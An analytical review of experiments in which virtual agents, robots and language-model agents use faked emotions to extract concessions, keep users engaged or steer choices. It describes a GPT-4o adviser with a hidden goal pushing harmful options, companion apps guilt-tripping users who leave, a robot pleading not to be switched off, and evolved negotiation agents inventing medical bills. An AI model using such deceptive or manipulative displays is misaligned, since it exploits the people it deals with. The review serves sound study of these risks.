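The angry agent gained 102 points more than the happy agent, a fairly large difference of about 0.75 standard deviations. Compared with an agent that showed no emotion, the angry agent gained 51 points more (about 0.39 standard deviations) and the happy agent 51 points less, but neither difference was statistically significant. Emotions had similar effects whether the agent expressed them in text or through facial expressions.

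Students mostly thought the anger was about their offers, not about them personally. That probably helped the agent, because Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) found that anger draws concessions only when it is directed at the offer.

De Melo and colleagues, like van Kleef, left out everyone who reached an agreement before the sixth round, reasoning that such people tend not to take the task seriously. Each group began with 24 to 27 students, but they kept 25 of those who saw a neutral face and only 16 of those who saw a happy one. If the agent's emotion influenced who settled early, the remaining groups are no longer strictly comparable.

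In the later comparison of avatars and programs, a program gained almost nothing by showing anger instead of a neutral face. There is therefore decent evidence that a machine does better by showing anger than happiness when people know it is a machine, but only weak evidence that it does better by showing anger than a neutral face. Part of the apparent benefit of anger comes from the comparison with happiness, because smiling at an offer makes it harder to get a better one.

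De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2012), in *The Effect of Virtual Agents' Emotion Displays and Appraisals*, added sadness and guilt, and let people consider leaving. They asked 204 people online to imagine selling phones to a virtual agent called David. All participants started with the same offer, which kept 655 of the 760 points for themselves. They watched a video of David's reaction, then gave their next offer and answered questions on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

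| | Neutral | Joy | Sadness | Anger | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points the participant would concede | 97 | 52 | 77 | 138 | 126 |
| David is likely to drop out | 3.12 | 2.07 | 4.41 | 4.46 | 4.55 |
| Participant is likely to drop out | 2.90 | 2.27 | 3.44 | 2.93 | 2.70 |
| Participant would negotiate with David again | 4.80 | 5.63 | 4.66 | 4.32 | 4.83 |

David's emotion accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in concessions. The only clear difference was between anger and joy, at 85 points (about 0.63 standard deviations). Concessions were 41 points larger (about 0.35 standard deviations) when David showed anger than when his face was neutral, but this difference was not statistically significant.

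The second row of the table supports the idea that people concede to anger because they fear losing the deal. Participants thought an angry David considerably more likely to drop out than a neutral one, but they thought the same of a sad or guilty David, so the effect was not specific to anger. The mediation analysis also suggests that displeasure mattered more than anger itself. Each extra point of perceived anger was associated with about 7.6 more points conceded. About 5 of these were explained by how good participants thought the offer was for David, while how much they thought he blamed them made no detectable difference.

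Participants only imagined the negotiation, so their answers may reflect what they think people do. In both studies, the agent's anger was also unrelated to any limit. The 2011 agent showed anger whatever the student offered, and David never made an offer. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to anger used as a bluffing agent would use it, but not how much better people do when an agent shows anger only at offers it will refuse.

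### Anger that the target suspects or knows is faked

People can act angry in two ways. In surface acting they show anger without feeling it, and in deep acting they work themselves up until they feel it. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and van Kleef, 2013) compared how the two affect the other negotiator. In the first experiment, held face to face, surface-acted anger made counterparts demand more than showing no emotion did. Lower trust accounted for the effect.

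According to Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*, participants in the second experiment were selling a car and watched a video of an actor playing a potential buyer. Those who saw surface-acted anger asked for a higher price than those who saw a neutral buyer, and those who saw deep-acted anger asked for the lowest price. Participants found the deep actor tougher and the surface actor less trustworthy.

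A machine's anger need not backfire just because the machine never feels it. Viewers could not see whether the actor felt angry, so they must have reacted to something in the performance, and a designer can copy the deep actor's face and voice as easily as the surface actor's. But the result does suggest that a crudely animated scowl could do worse than no expression.

*Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (Campagna et al., 2016) reports four studies in which negotiators who faked anger gained little immediate benefit and suffered a considerable, lasting disadvantage, which the researchers call blowback. The damage appeared after the negotiation, in how the other side carried out the deal and in later exchanges.

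In a follow-up study, *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, Jang and Bottom had pairs of people negotiate a software contract by instant message and paid them a dollar for every 1,000 points. They told some buyers to express anger and others to stay neutral, and also paid them for doing so convincingly. The angry buyers won no significant concessions. Sellers then privately decided how much to spend on the software's quality. Anger tended to reduce both their trust and their effort, so angry buyers ended up with less.

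Jang and Bottom criticise earlier research for relying on scripted opponents and low stakes. They cite a review of 142 studies, of which 85 percent used a human accomplice or a computer program to show the anger and only 6 percent tied participants' pay directly to the outcome of the negotiation. People may give away lottery tickets to placate an angry stranger but hold on to their own money. This objection applies fully to the studies with computer agents, which rewarded participants with lottery chances, flat fees or course credit.

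The objection to scripted opponents matters less for artificial agents, since many expressive agents are themselves scripted. Software also avoids some of the difficulties people have. Of the 37 buyers told to show anger, 11 earned no bonus because the seller barely noticed any, whereas a program sends its angry message every time. Jang and Bottom also found that people strongly dislike faking anger and generally consider it unethical. That reluctance limits how often people use the tactic, but it does not restrain a program, and the principal who deploys one may never see the angry messages.

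In *So you want me to believe you're happy or angry*, Ye, Lelieveld and colleagues (2023) asked people to imagine negotiating a pay rise. They told participants both what the other side felt and what it expressed, so participants knew for certain when anger was false. In the first experiment, 144 people took the role of employees who had suggested a 5.5 percent rise to their supervisor. In the second, 176 people took the role of supervisors who had offered 5.5 percent. The table gives the average rise they then requested or offered.

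| What the other side felt and showed | Employee's request | Supervisor's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Felt happy, showed happiness | 5.95% | 5.53% |
| Felt happy, showed anger | 5.25% | 5.57% |
| Felt angry, showed happiness | 5.14% | 5.66% |
| Felt angry, showed anger | 4.82% | 6.08% |

Genuine, open anger drew the largest concessions in both experiments. Anger that people knew was fake had no effect on supervisors, but it lowered employees' requests by 0.7 percentage points. The employees also guessed that a happy supervisor who showed anger would agree to less than one who showed happiness. They may have reasoned that a supervisor who pretends to be angry intends to be difficult. If so, exposing anger as fake does not always remove the pressure, particularly when the sender controls the outcome.

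Ye and colleagues told people whether the other side's anger was real, but not whether it gave a false impression of that side's limit. A supervisor, for example, can be truly furious about a 5.5 percent request and still be able to afford it.

### When anger backfires

**Alternatives.** A buyer who can get a similar camera elsewhere loses less if an angry seller refuses to deal. In the worked example, let *a* be the buyer's gain from the next-best purchase. Repeating the $60 offer is then worth 40*p* + *a*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.47, this exceeds the $20 gained by offering $80 if *a* is more than $2.50. The figure is so low because the anger had made offering $80 only slightly better than repeating $60, but even a buyer certain that the seller's limit was $80 would refuse to pay it if another shop sold the camera for less.

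In experiments with people, anger consistently wins no concessions from someone with a strong alternative, according to Jang and Bottom. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) argue that anger can also destroy deals, because negotiators who can leave are more likely to walk away from an angry counterpart. For machines, the only evidence is the imagined negotiation with David, in which participants were about as likely to leave an angry agent as a neutral one. They had no better offer elsewhere, so the study hardly tests the effect of a strong alternative.

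People with more power than their opponent do not lower their demands in response to anger. In 2011, de Melo and colleagues expected the same to hold for computer agents but left testing this to future work. Targets with equal or less power may concede and then retaliate. In *Beyond negotiated outcomes*, Wang, Northcraft and Van Kleef found that negotiators with equal power openly conceded to an angry opponent but covertly sabotaged them because they felt mistreated. An agent that measured only the agreed price would record such a negotiation as a success despite the sabotage.

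**Moral issues.** Dehghani, Gratch and Carnevale, in *Interpersonal Effects of Emotions in Morally-charged Negotiations*, asked 214 people to imagine that an earthquake had cut off their town and that they had to divide medicine, food, water and money with another family. The computer agent they negotiated with showed either anger or sadness in three of the 12 rounds. Some participants had said beforehand that giving up the medicine would be wrong however great the benefits. They conceded less medicine to the angry agent than to the sad one, by about half a standard deviation. They also conceded less to the angry agent than other participants did.

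Dehghani and colleagues conclude that anger can backfire when people attach moral significance to what is at stake. That is plausible, but the study had no agent with a neutral face, so the result could also mean that sadness softened people while anger had no effect. The researchers also did not assign participants their moral views, so people who refuse to trade medicine may differ from the others in more than those views.

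The findings on blowback and sabotage suggest that negotiators who show anger often face the consequences after the price is settled. In a third experiment by Ye and colleagues, supervisors were less likely to give a year-end bonus to an employee who had feigned anger than to one who had hidden real anger by acting happy.

Anger can also help the sender in a later negotiation. De Melo and colleagues describe research in which people kept conceding in a second negotiation to someone who had been angry in the first, apparently because they now thought of that person as tough. Those people could not choose whether to face the same opponent again.

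In negotiations with machines, participants said they were less willing to negotiate again with an angry David than with a joyful one, but not clearly less willing than with a neutral one. In the coin-dividing experiment by Antos and colleagues, people chose which agent to deal with next, and they preferred an angry agent to a smiling one if both had bargained selfishly. Neither experiment let people discover that an agent's anger had misrepresented its limit, a discovery that would give a regular customer the most reason to go elsewhere.

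## Regret, friendliness and distress as cover for exploitation

Anger wins concessions by making the target worry about losing the deal. Regret, friendliness and distress can win them too. A partner who looks sorry after a betrayal seems likely to behave better next time, so the target may put off retaliating. A warm adviser seems to be on the target's side, so the target may not check the advice. Regret and friendliness work mainly through what the target infers about the sender, while distress works more on the target's feelings, by making refusal seem unkind. The same displays can be honest and useful, as when regret after a mistake restores cooperation.

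### Regret from an extortionist

De Melo and Terada tested whether friendly facial expressions help an extortion strategy succeed. They recruited 321 people online to each play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program they believed was another participant. The program used either the extortion strategy or the generous one. Its face displayed emotions according to either the cooperative policy, which includes regret after exploiting the participant, or the competitive one. Before each new round, participants estimated how likely the program was to cooperate.

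Participants cooperated about 31 percentage points more with the generous program than with the extortionist, and about 10 points more when the displays were cooperative. The displays clearly affected cooperation with the generous program (*P* = 0.003) but not with the extortionist (*P* = 0.447). The effect was about 15 percentage points for the generous program and 3 for the extortionist, based on a rough calculation from the published test statistics.

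De Melo and Terada conclude that an extortionist's displays have no effect on behaviour, but their data don't support a conclusion that strong. On the same rough calculation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the extortionist runs from about −5 to +11 points, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. The standard test of whether the displays mattered more for one strategy than the other fell just short of significance (*P* = 0.068). They also report a planned comparison with *P* < 0.001, but it tests whether people cooperated more in the generous group with cooperative displays than in the other three groups. Two of those three faced an extortionist, so the large effect of strategy alone could produce that result.

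Participants seemed to doubt that the extortionist's emotions were genuine, rating them 3.98 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.94 for the generous program. The gap came from the cooperative displays, since competitive displays seemed equally genuine from both programs. De Melo and Terada suggest that people dismissed the extortionist's friendliness as fake, and that emotions matter less when a player's actions leave little doubt about its intentions.

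Another possible reason is that participants often saw the same neutral face under both policies. After mutual defection, the extortionist's face stays neutral and it keeps defecting unless its opponent cooperates first. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues note that mutual defection was the most frequent outcome with the extortionist, and participants stuck there saw neither regret nor joy.

The players' interests conflict only partly, over how to divide the gains. Cooperating is still the most profitable reply to an extortionist, so a participant persuaded by the agent's expressions of regret to keep cooperating would earn slightly more. But the participant would also give up the only way to press for a fairer split, which is to refuse to cooperate. Refusing cannot change a fixed program, but it could influence a principal who adjusts the program when its earnings fall.

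The experiment does not establish that the extortionist's regret created a false belief. Cooperative displays made participants expect more cooperation, but de Melo and Terada tested this across both strategies together. The evidence of misleading displays is clearer for the generous program, since participants cooperated less with it when it showed joy at exploiting them and regret at mutual cooperation. Because no group saw a neutral face, however, the results don't show how much the competitive displays discouraged cooperation and how much the cooperative ones encouraged it.

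### Soothed feelings, guarded moves

The event-level study by Angelika-Nikita and colleagues reanalyses the same experiment, using 6,380 rounds from 319 participants. It looks at what people felt after each outcome instead of averaging over the whole game. Participants picked joy, anger, sadness, regret or neutral after learning the outcome but before seeing their partner's reaction.

The researchers measured "selfless feelings" as how often people felt joy after mutual cooperation minus how often they felt it after exploiting their partner. For example, a group that reports joy after 80 percent of mutual cooperation and 30 percent of successful betrayals scores 50 points. Cooperative displays raised this score about as much for the extortionist as for the generous program. People facing an apologetic extortionist took relatively more pleasure in cooperating with it and less in exploiting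 it back.

The 2020 analysis found only a weak trend in joy. This may be because cooperative displays increase joy after one outcome and reduce it after another, so the two changes partly cancel out in an average.

These feelings had little connection with what people did next. The outcome of a round predicted the next choice better than whether the player had enjoyed it. The one exception was that players who felt joy at mutual cooperation were more likely to cooperate again if their partner's displays were cooperative, whichever strategy the partner followed. An extortionist's friendly displays might therefore prolong cooperation already under way. But these players had reached mutual cooperation partly through their own choices, so they may have been more trusting to begin with.

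So it seems possible to soothe someone's feelings while their behaviour stays guarded. The experiment by Antos and colleagues supports this, since a selfish agent's smile kept people negotiating longer but did not lead them to give up more. The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma has two weaknesses, however. Participants knew that their partner could see the feelings they reported, so they may have hidden their glee from a polite partner and admitted it to one that gloated. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each participant's 20 rounds as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

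An extortionist could still benefit from soothing its partners' feelings if they were able to leave, complain or warn the next player. Participants could do none of these and had to play all 20 rounds. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues suggest that displays affect people's impression of a partner and the prospects for dealing with it again. This would help reconcile the results with the Bayesian model of Terada and colleagues, which rates extortionists as more prosocial when they display cooperative emotions. The model may be better at describing reputations than moves. It also gives every display full weight, whereas people who doubt an extortionist's expressions presumably give them less.

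### A robot that asks to stay on

A distressed sender only has to seem hurt, not cooperative or trustworthy. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. They planned a week of activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with the others. An experimenter in another room chose its replies.

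A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot begged them not to, saying it was scared that it would not get light again. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not.

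The robot's earlier friendliness did not detectably affect whether people switched it off. Those who switched off an objecting robot hesitated for 14.4 seconds if it had been businesslike and 6.2 seconds if it had been sociable. Horstmann and colleagues think the businesslike robot's sudden outburst clashed with people's impression of it as a machine. Participants with strongly negative attitudes towards robots took about the same time whether or not the robot objected.

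The robot's objection combined a request with a display of fear, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. A calm "please leave me on" might have worked nearly as well, especially since the experimenter had just said that data was being saved. Participants' explanations give some support to both. Of the 14 who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will, though some gave more than one reason.

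Participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and nobody stood to gain from it, so there was hardly any conflict of interest. The result is therefore weak evidence of how far people would go to spare a machine when doing so harms their own interests. The conflict would be real for a home robot whose maker earns money only while it is running. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bartneck and colleagues replaced the learner in Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot. All the participants gave it the maximum shock when the experimenter told them to, although many were uncomfortable.

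The eight who felt sorry for the robot may have believed that it was afraid. By the behavioural definition, they believed this if they would have switched the robot off after learning that it could feel no fear. Horstmann and colleagues did not test whether they would have, and some people may have gone along with the robot's fear as they would with a character's in a story. The experiment shows that distress, or at least a distressed request, changes people's choices, but it is only indirect evidence that they held a false belief.

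### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps sell conversation with an artificial friend, partner or confidant. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so the company gains when people stay longer, and its interests conflict with those of a user who wants to leave.

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was manipulative. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies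 implied that leaving would hurt the companion.

The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can say goodbye without manipulation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as a sign that such manipulation is a design choice. But the audit does not establish intent, because De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the other companies wrote these tactics into their apps or the models learned them in training.

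To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. Participants then said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The table gives averages.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent after the reply | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 15.9 | 0.23 |
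| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 97.8 | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words, and forbids them to go | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| Complains that it did not get an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 41.7 | 0.93 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The plea in the last row showed distress most clearly but had the smallest effect, keeping people for about 26 extra seconds, compared with 82 for the promise of one more thing, which expresses hardly any emotion.

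Some of the difference may have nothing to do with emotion, because the neutral reply closed the conversation while the others left the user something to respond to. A friendly question about the user's plans for the evening might also have kept people in the conversation, but the experiment did not test one.

In a mediation analysis, curiosity explained much of the effect of the unfinished message. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five manipulative replies, though not why they stayed longer. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they were leaving. After the plea, 54 percent of those who wrote back were polite, and some reassured Jessie. About 21 percent pushed back, including one who told Jessie that it was going to stop existing.

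The politeness suggests that refusing can feel rude even when it doesn't cause guilt. A 15-minute chat with a stranger is also a poor test of guilt, which may grow over months with the same companion. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that a 15-minute conversation had no more effect than a five-minute one, but it tested only the promise of one more thing.

Expressing distress can also drive users away. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a farewell and one of the replies, then asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 70.0 after the plea, 45.6 after a neutral reply and 43.0 after the promise of one more thing. The plea also made people more inclined to speak badly of the app. A company that tracks how many users it loses therefore has a reason to drop the plea but not the promise, although people rated both as more manipulative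 than the neutral reply. These were stated intentions about an imaginary company, and real users may be more attached to their companions.

None of these experiments measured whether people believed that Jessie needed them. Longer conversations are poor evidence of that belief, since an angry user who writes back to correct the companion also stays longer. The experiments show that the plea changed users' choices when most had already decided to leave. This fits manipulation better than deception, even though the plea is false.

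Two more recent papers suggest that these displays occur beyond one audit, but neither repeats the farewell experiments. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) mentions earlier work on companions that act disappointed when users leave. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found that curiosity was the emotion Replika displayed most often, and suggests that this curiosity keeps users talking, but its users were simulated, so it cannot show that people would stay longer.

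### Friendly advisers with hidden goals

A display of friendliness can do more damage when the target has come for advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people consult a GPT-4o agent about either purchases or emotional problems. Each case had one good option and three harmful ones. For a purchase, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one over budget, and one with a low initial price but high recurring fees. Participants rated all four options, discussed them with the agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

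The agent had three versions, all of which knew the participant's personality traits. The first tried to help. The second had a hidden goal and earned 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best option. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The table shows the share of cases in which participants changed their preferred option.

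| | Helpful agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases, switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems, switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems, switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8 percent for the helpful agent and 62.3 percent for the one with only a hidden goal, but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

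The agent with the list mostly chose pleasant tactics. It tried to make the participant feel good in 45.8 percent of its replies about emotional problems and 29.8 percent of those about purchases, and appealed to guilt in only 5.1 and 2.4 percent. An agent that can choose freely may therefore prefer charm to distress, at least with someone who wants its advice.

The charm may not have caused the harm, because the agent also used diversion, selective justification and some invented information, and the researchers did not vary its tone separately. Having the list made little difference to how often people switched to a harmful option. Testing the effect of friendliness would require two agents that gave the same bad advice, one warmly and one coldly.

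The conflict of interest was built into the agent's points, but the participants had no money at stake and were choosing on behalf of an imaginary user, so only their stated preference changed. The evidence of a false belief is better here than in the companion-app experiments, because between 76 and 87 percent of those who met a manipulative agent found it helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13 percent of participants who met the agent without the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 29 percent of those who met the agent with it. For emotional problems, the figures were 8 and 10 percent. Sabour and colleagues did not ask everyone directly whether they suspected the agent, so some people may have had doubts they did not mention.

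## Emotional tactics learned by language-model agents

In most experiments so far, a researcher decided which emotion an agent would show and when. An agent can also learn this itself by trying different displays and keeping those that raise its payoff, so the designer does not need to know why a display works. Researchers have done this since 2025 with language models that negotiate with each other, but the idea is older.

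### Planning smiles from recordings of people

Hoegen, Stratou and Gratch (2017), in *Incorporating Emotion Perception into Opponent Modeling for Social Dilemmas*, recorded 370 people playing the prisoner's dilemma in pairs over a silent video link. Each pair played ten rounds. In each round, both players got 5 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got nothing. The researchers discarded pairs whose faces their software tracked poorly, which left 296 people.

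A statistical model predicted a player's next move from the history of the game and the other player's facial movements in the six seconds after each result. It was right 74.4 percent of the time, compared with 74.2 percent for a version that ignored faces. Faces therefore added almost nothing overall, though they helped a little more after rounds in which somebody had defected.

Hoegen and colleagues then used the model as a stand-in for a human opponent. A program searched possible sequences of moves and chose the expressions that made the simulated opponent most likely to cooperate. With a neutral face, the best plan included four defections and scored 70 points. When the program could choose the expression, it chose a broad smile that raised the cheeks, and the best plan included eight defections and scored 90. The simulated opponent cooperated in every round of both plans.

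Few people would forgive eight betrayals because the betrayer smiled. One player in the recordings let the other exploit them in all ten rounds, but the researchers expected most human opponents to change strategy, and they left testing with people to later work. Their closer analysis also suggests that smiling would backfire. A model trained only on rounds that followed a betrayal predicted less cooperation from the other player when the betrayer smiled. The planner had probably found a weakness in the simulated opponent that real players don't have.

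### How EvoEmo evolves an emotion policy

In *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents haggle over second-hand goods and rented homes, and an evolutionary method improves the buyer's policy for choosing which emotion to express. The buyer can express anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise, or stay neutral.

The core of the policy is a transition matrix, a seven-by-seven table whose rows stand for the buyer's current emotion and whose columns stand for its next one. If the entry in the anger row and sadness column is 0.4, an angry buyer has a 40 percent chance of turning sad on its next turn. The program picks the next emotion at random, using the probabilities in the current row, and adds a sentence such as "You feel angry" to the buyer's prompt. The language model then writes the message and makes the offer.

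In this matrix, the next emotion depends only on the current one, not on the seller's latest offer, so a buyer may turn angry right after a generous concession. The language model can still fit its words to the conversation, but the seller cannot use reverse appraisal to infer from the buyer's emotion how the buyer evaluates the latest offer.

After each negotiation, the program calculates a reward. It is zero if the talks fail. If they succeed, it is:

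reward = α × *b* ÷ (1 + log *e*)

Here *e* is the number of turns, α is a constant, and *b* is the buyer's share of the available savings:

*b* = (asking price − final price) ÷ (asking price − seller's cost)

Suppose a seller asks $100 for a camera that cost $60. A final price of $80 gives a *b* of 0.5. With α at 1 and natural logarithms, the buyer scores 0.15 if it reaches that price in ten turns and 0.19 if it does so in five. To score 0.19 in ten turns, it would have to get the price down to about $75. Speed therefore affects the score considerably, and the formula has no term for honesty.

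The evolution runs as follows:

1. The program creates 20 policies, each with its own set of random emotion sequences, such as neutral, sad, sad, angry.
2. Each policy negotiates and receives a reward.
3. In selection, the program picks policies as parents, favouring those with higher rewards. The best quarter also pass unchanged into the next generation.
4. In crossover, it cuts two parents' sequences at a random point and joins the start of one to the end of the other.
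5. In mutation, it replaces some of the emotions at random.
6. It counts how often each emotion follows each other emotion in the new sequences, and updates the matrix.
7. It repeats steps 2 to 6, for five generations in the main experiments.

The update in step 6 is gradual. Suppose anger occurs ten times in the new sequences and sadness follows it six times. The program adds 0.1 to the count for each of the seven possible transitions so that none becomes impossible, which gives an estimate of (6 + 0.1) ÷ (10 + 0.7), or 0.57. The new entry combines 70 percent of the old entry with 30 percent of this estimate. If all seven emotions were equally likely before, the new entry is 0.7 × 0.143 + 0.3 × 0.57, or 0.27. Switching from anger to sadness has become almost twice as likely in one generation because buyers that did so got better deals, for whatever reason.

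### What the evolved buyers achieved

Long and colleagues took 20 scenarios from a collection of negotiations over Craigslist advertisements, with prices from $50 to $5,000. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played buyer and seller, which made nine pairings. In all nine, evolved buyers saved more than buyers with no emotion prompt and buyers with one fixed emotion. The table shows how results changed with the number of iterations.

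| Iterations | Buyer's savings | Talks that ended in a deal | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 90% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 35.4% | 99% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 100% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 100% | 5.5 |

The savings are hard to interpret because the paper defines them in two ways. The main text measures the price cut as a percentage of the seller's first price, and the appendix measures it as a percentage of the gap between that price and the seller's cost. For the $100 camera that cost the seller $60, a saving of 41.7 percent means a final price of about $58 under the first definition, which is below cost, and about $83 under the second.

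The test was also easy, because Long and colleagues tested the policies against the same fixed sellers they had evolved them against. A policy that exploited a quirk in one seller would do well in this test but might fail against any other seller, much like the planned smiles. Repeating the negotiations would correct for lucky results but not for a policy's reliance on such quirks.

Seller models seem to have quirks in how they respond to emotion. When buyers kept one emotion throughout, GPT-5-mini sellers gave better prices to angry and disgusted buyers, while DeepSeek sellers responded more to sad and fearful ones. Gemini sellers hardly responded to any fixed emotion, but the evolved policies still beat them. A convincing test would evolve policies on some sellers and products and try them on others.

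### Who was manipulating whom

Long and colleagues also write that sellers learned through EvoEmo's optimisation to manipulate buyers by inventing deadlines, hinting at rival buyers and making false claims about a product's condition. But EvoEmo optimised only the buyers and kept the sellers fixed, so any tactics the sellers used must have come from their underlying models or their prompts.

In one reported threat, the seller said the price would rise unless the buyer committed within five rounds. The published seller prompt forbids raising the price above the last offer. If that prompt was in use, the threat was a bluff, and no evolution was needed to produce it.

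The buyers' behaviour in the published transcripts is at least as manipulative. A buyer with a target price of $108 for a $120 chandelier sighs heavily and says that $60 is all it can afford. It later offers $85, adding that it would have to skip meals, and ends up paying $100. Another buyer, with a target price of $2,700 for a car, says that $2,000 is all it has left after medical bills, then pays $2,500. The medical bills were made up, and both buyers paid more than the limit they had claimed.

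These pleas are poor evidence that the buyers learned to deceive from reward alone, because the designers prompted them to use emotional tactics to influence the seller. Evolution adjusted only the sequence of emotions. Whether a purely reward-trained display would count as deception depends on whether it misleads the target about something relevant.

The transcripts also don't establish that the pleas worked. The chandelier seller dropped from $120 to $105 after the first one, but it might have done the same for an unemotional counteroffer of $60. Its prompt allowed it only to hold or lower its price, and told it to consider accepting once the gap was within $10. Some of the transcripts are also muddled. One buyer writes what appear to be the seller's lines, and another thanks a seller for agreeing to a price the seller has just refused. Several sellers sigh about how hard it is to part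 with the goods, and the published seller prompt has a slot for an emotion, so the sellers in those transcripts may not have been as neutral as the design required.

### Choosing an emotion and putting it into words

EvoEmo chooses an emotion but leaves the wording to an ordinary language model. The same instruction to be angry can produce a firm refusal with a specific counteroffer, or an empty ultimatum followed by a concession. *EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the choice of emotion and the wording separately.

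The agent learned entirely from a fixed record of 8,000 practice negotiations for each type of problem, so it never had to negotiate during training. Qwen3.5-Plus played both sides, and one side received random emotions from a list of 28.

A selector learned which emotion to use in each situation. It was rewarded when the other side conceded more than the agent did, with a bonus for reaching a deal and a penalty if the talks broke down. A smaller language model, with 7 billion parameters, learned to word the messages. It first imitated the best quarter of the recorded messages, and further training pushed it towards messages that a judge model had scored highly.

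The researchers tested the agent on 20 new scenarios in each of four domains: collecting a debt, agreeing on a waiting time for disaster rescue, scheduling surgery and setting a student's bedtime. Their main measure, utility, is the share of the possible gain that the agent secured, with failed negotiations counted as zero. The table shows average utility in percent.

| Agent | Debt | Rescue | Surgery | Bedtime |
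|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no emotion policy | 5.0 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 45.9 |
| Small model, no emotion policy | 8.8 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 15.0 |
| Random emotions | 40.6 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 43.8 |
| Large model with learned selector | 63.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| Small model with learned selector and wording | 72.2 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 52.6 |

Used alone, the selector did very well at debt collection, but the large model did better without it in rescue and surgery. That supports the argument for training the wording too. But the full system scored below the untrained small model in rescue and only about five points above it in surgery. With 20 scenarios, each average has a standard error of around ten points, so the surgery result could easily be chance.

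The evidence is much stronger for debt. On another 100 debt scenarios, the full system outscored six versions of three alternative training methods by 6.9 to 25.3 points, although not all the differences were statistically significant. It also scored 68.9 against both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which had played no part in its training record. This is a better test than EvoEmo's, and it suggests that the tactics do not depend on one particular opponent. However, utility fell to 13.3 against a much smaller Qwen model, and an agent trained on debt scored only 9.8 when negotiating a bedtime.

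Long and colleagues tested whether emotion mattered by removing the emotion labels from both training and use, in the debt domain only. Utility fell from 69.8 to 55.0 for agents that had only imitated good messages, and from 72.2 to 38.4 for the full system. Most of the full system's drop came from failed talks, as the share of talks that ended in a deal fell from 90 to 50 percent. When the full system did reach a deal, it secured 76.7 percent of the possible gain without emotion labels, compared with 80.2 percent with them.

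Long and colleagues conclude that an explicit emotion makes the agent carry out its strategy more reliably. The result fits this claim about the agent well, but it does not establish that the debtor responded to the emotion. The fall seen without emotion labels may also have a simpler explanation. The training messages had been written to match the labels, so a model trained without them had to imitate a mixture of angry, sad and cheerful messages with nothing to indicate which was wanted.

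In the debt domain, random emotion labels raised utility from 5.0 to 40.6, even though an agent that draws its emotions at random cannot time them strategically. Developers train language models to be polite and accommodating, which is a disadvantage in debt collection. Perhaps almost any emotional instruction disrupts this tendency.

### Choosing emotions during the negotiation

*EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) chooses the agent's emotion during the negotiation, without training in advance. Three components each recommend an emotion. One uses a table of payoffs for pairs of emotions, another learns from rewards as the negotiation proceeds, and the third asks a language model which emotion would be psychologically plausible. A coordinating program weighs the recommendations by how reliable each component has been.

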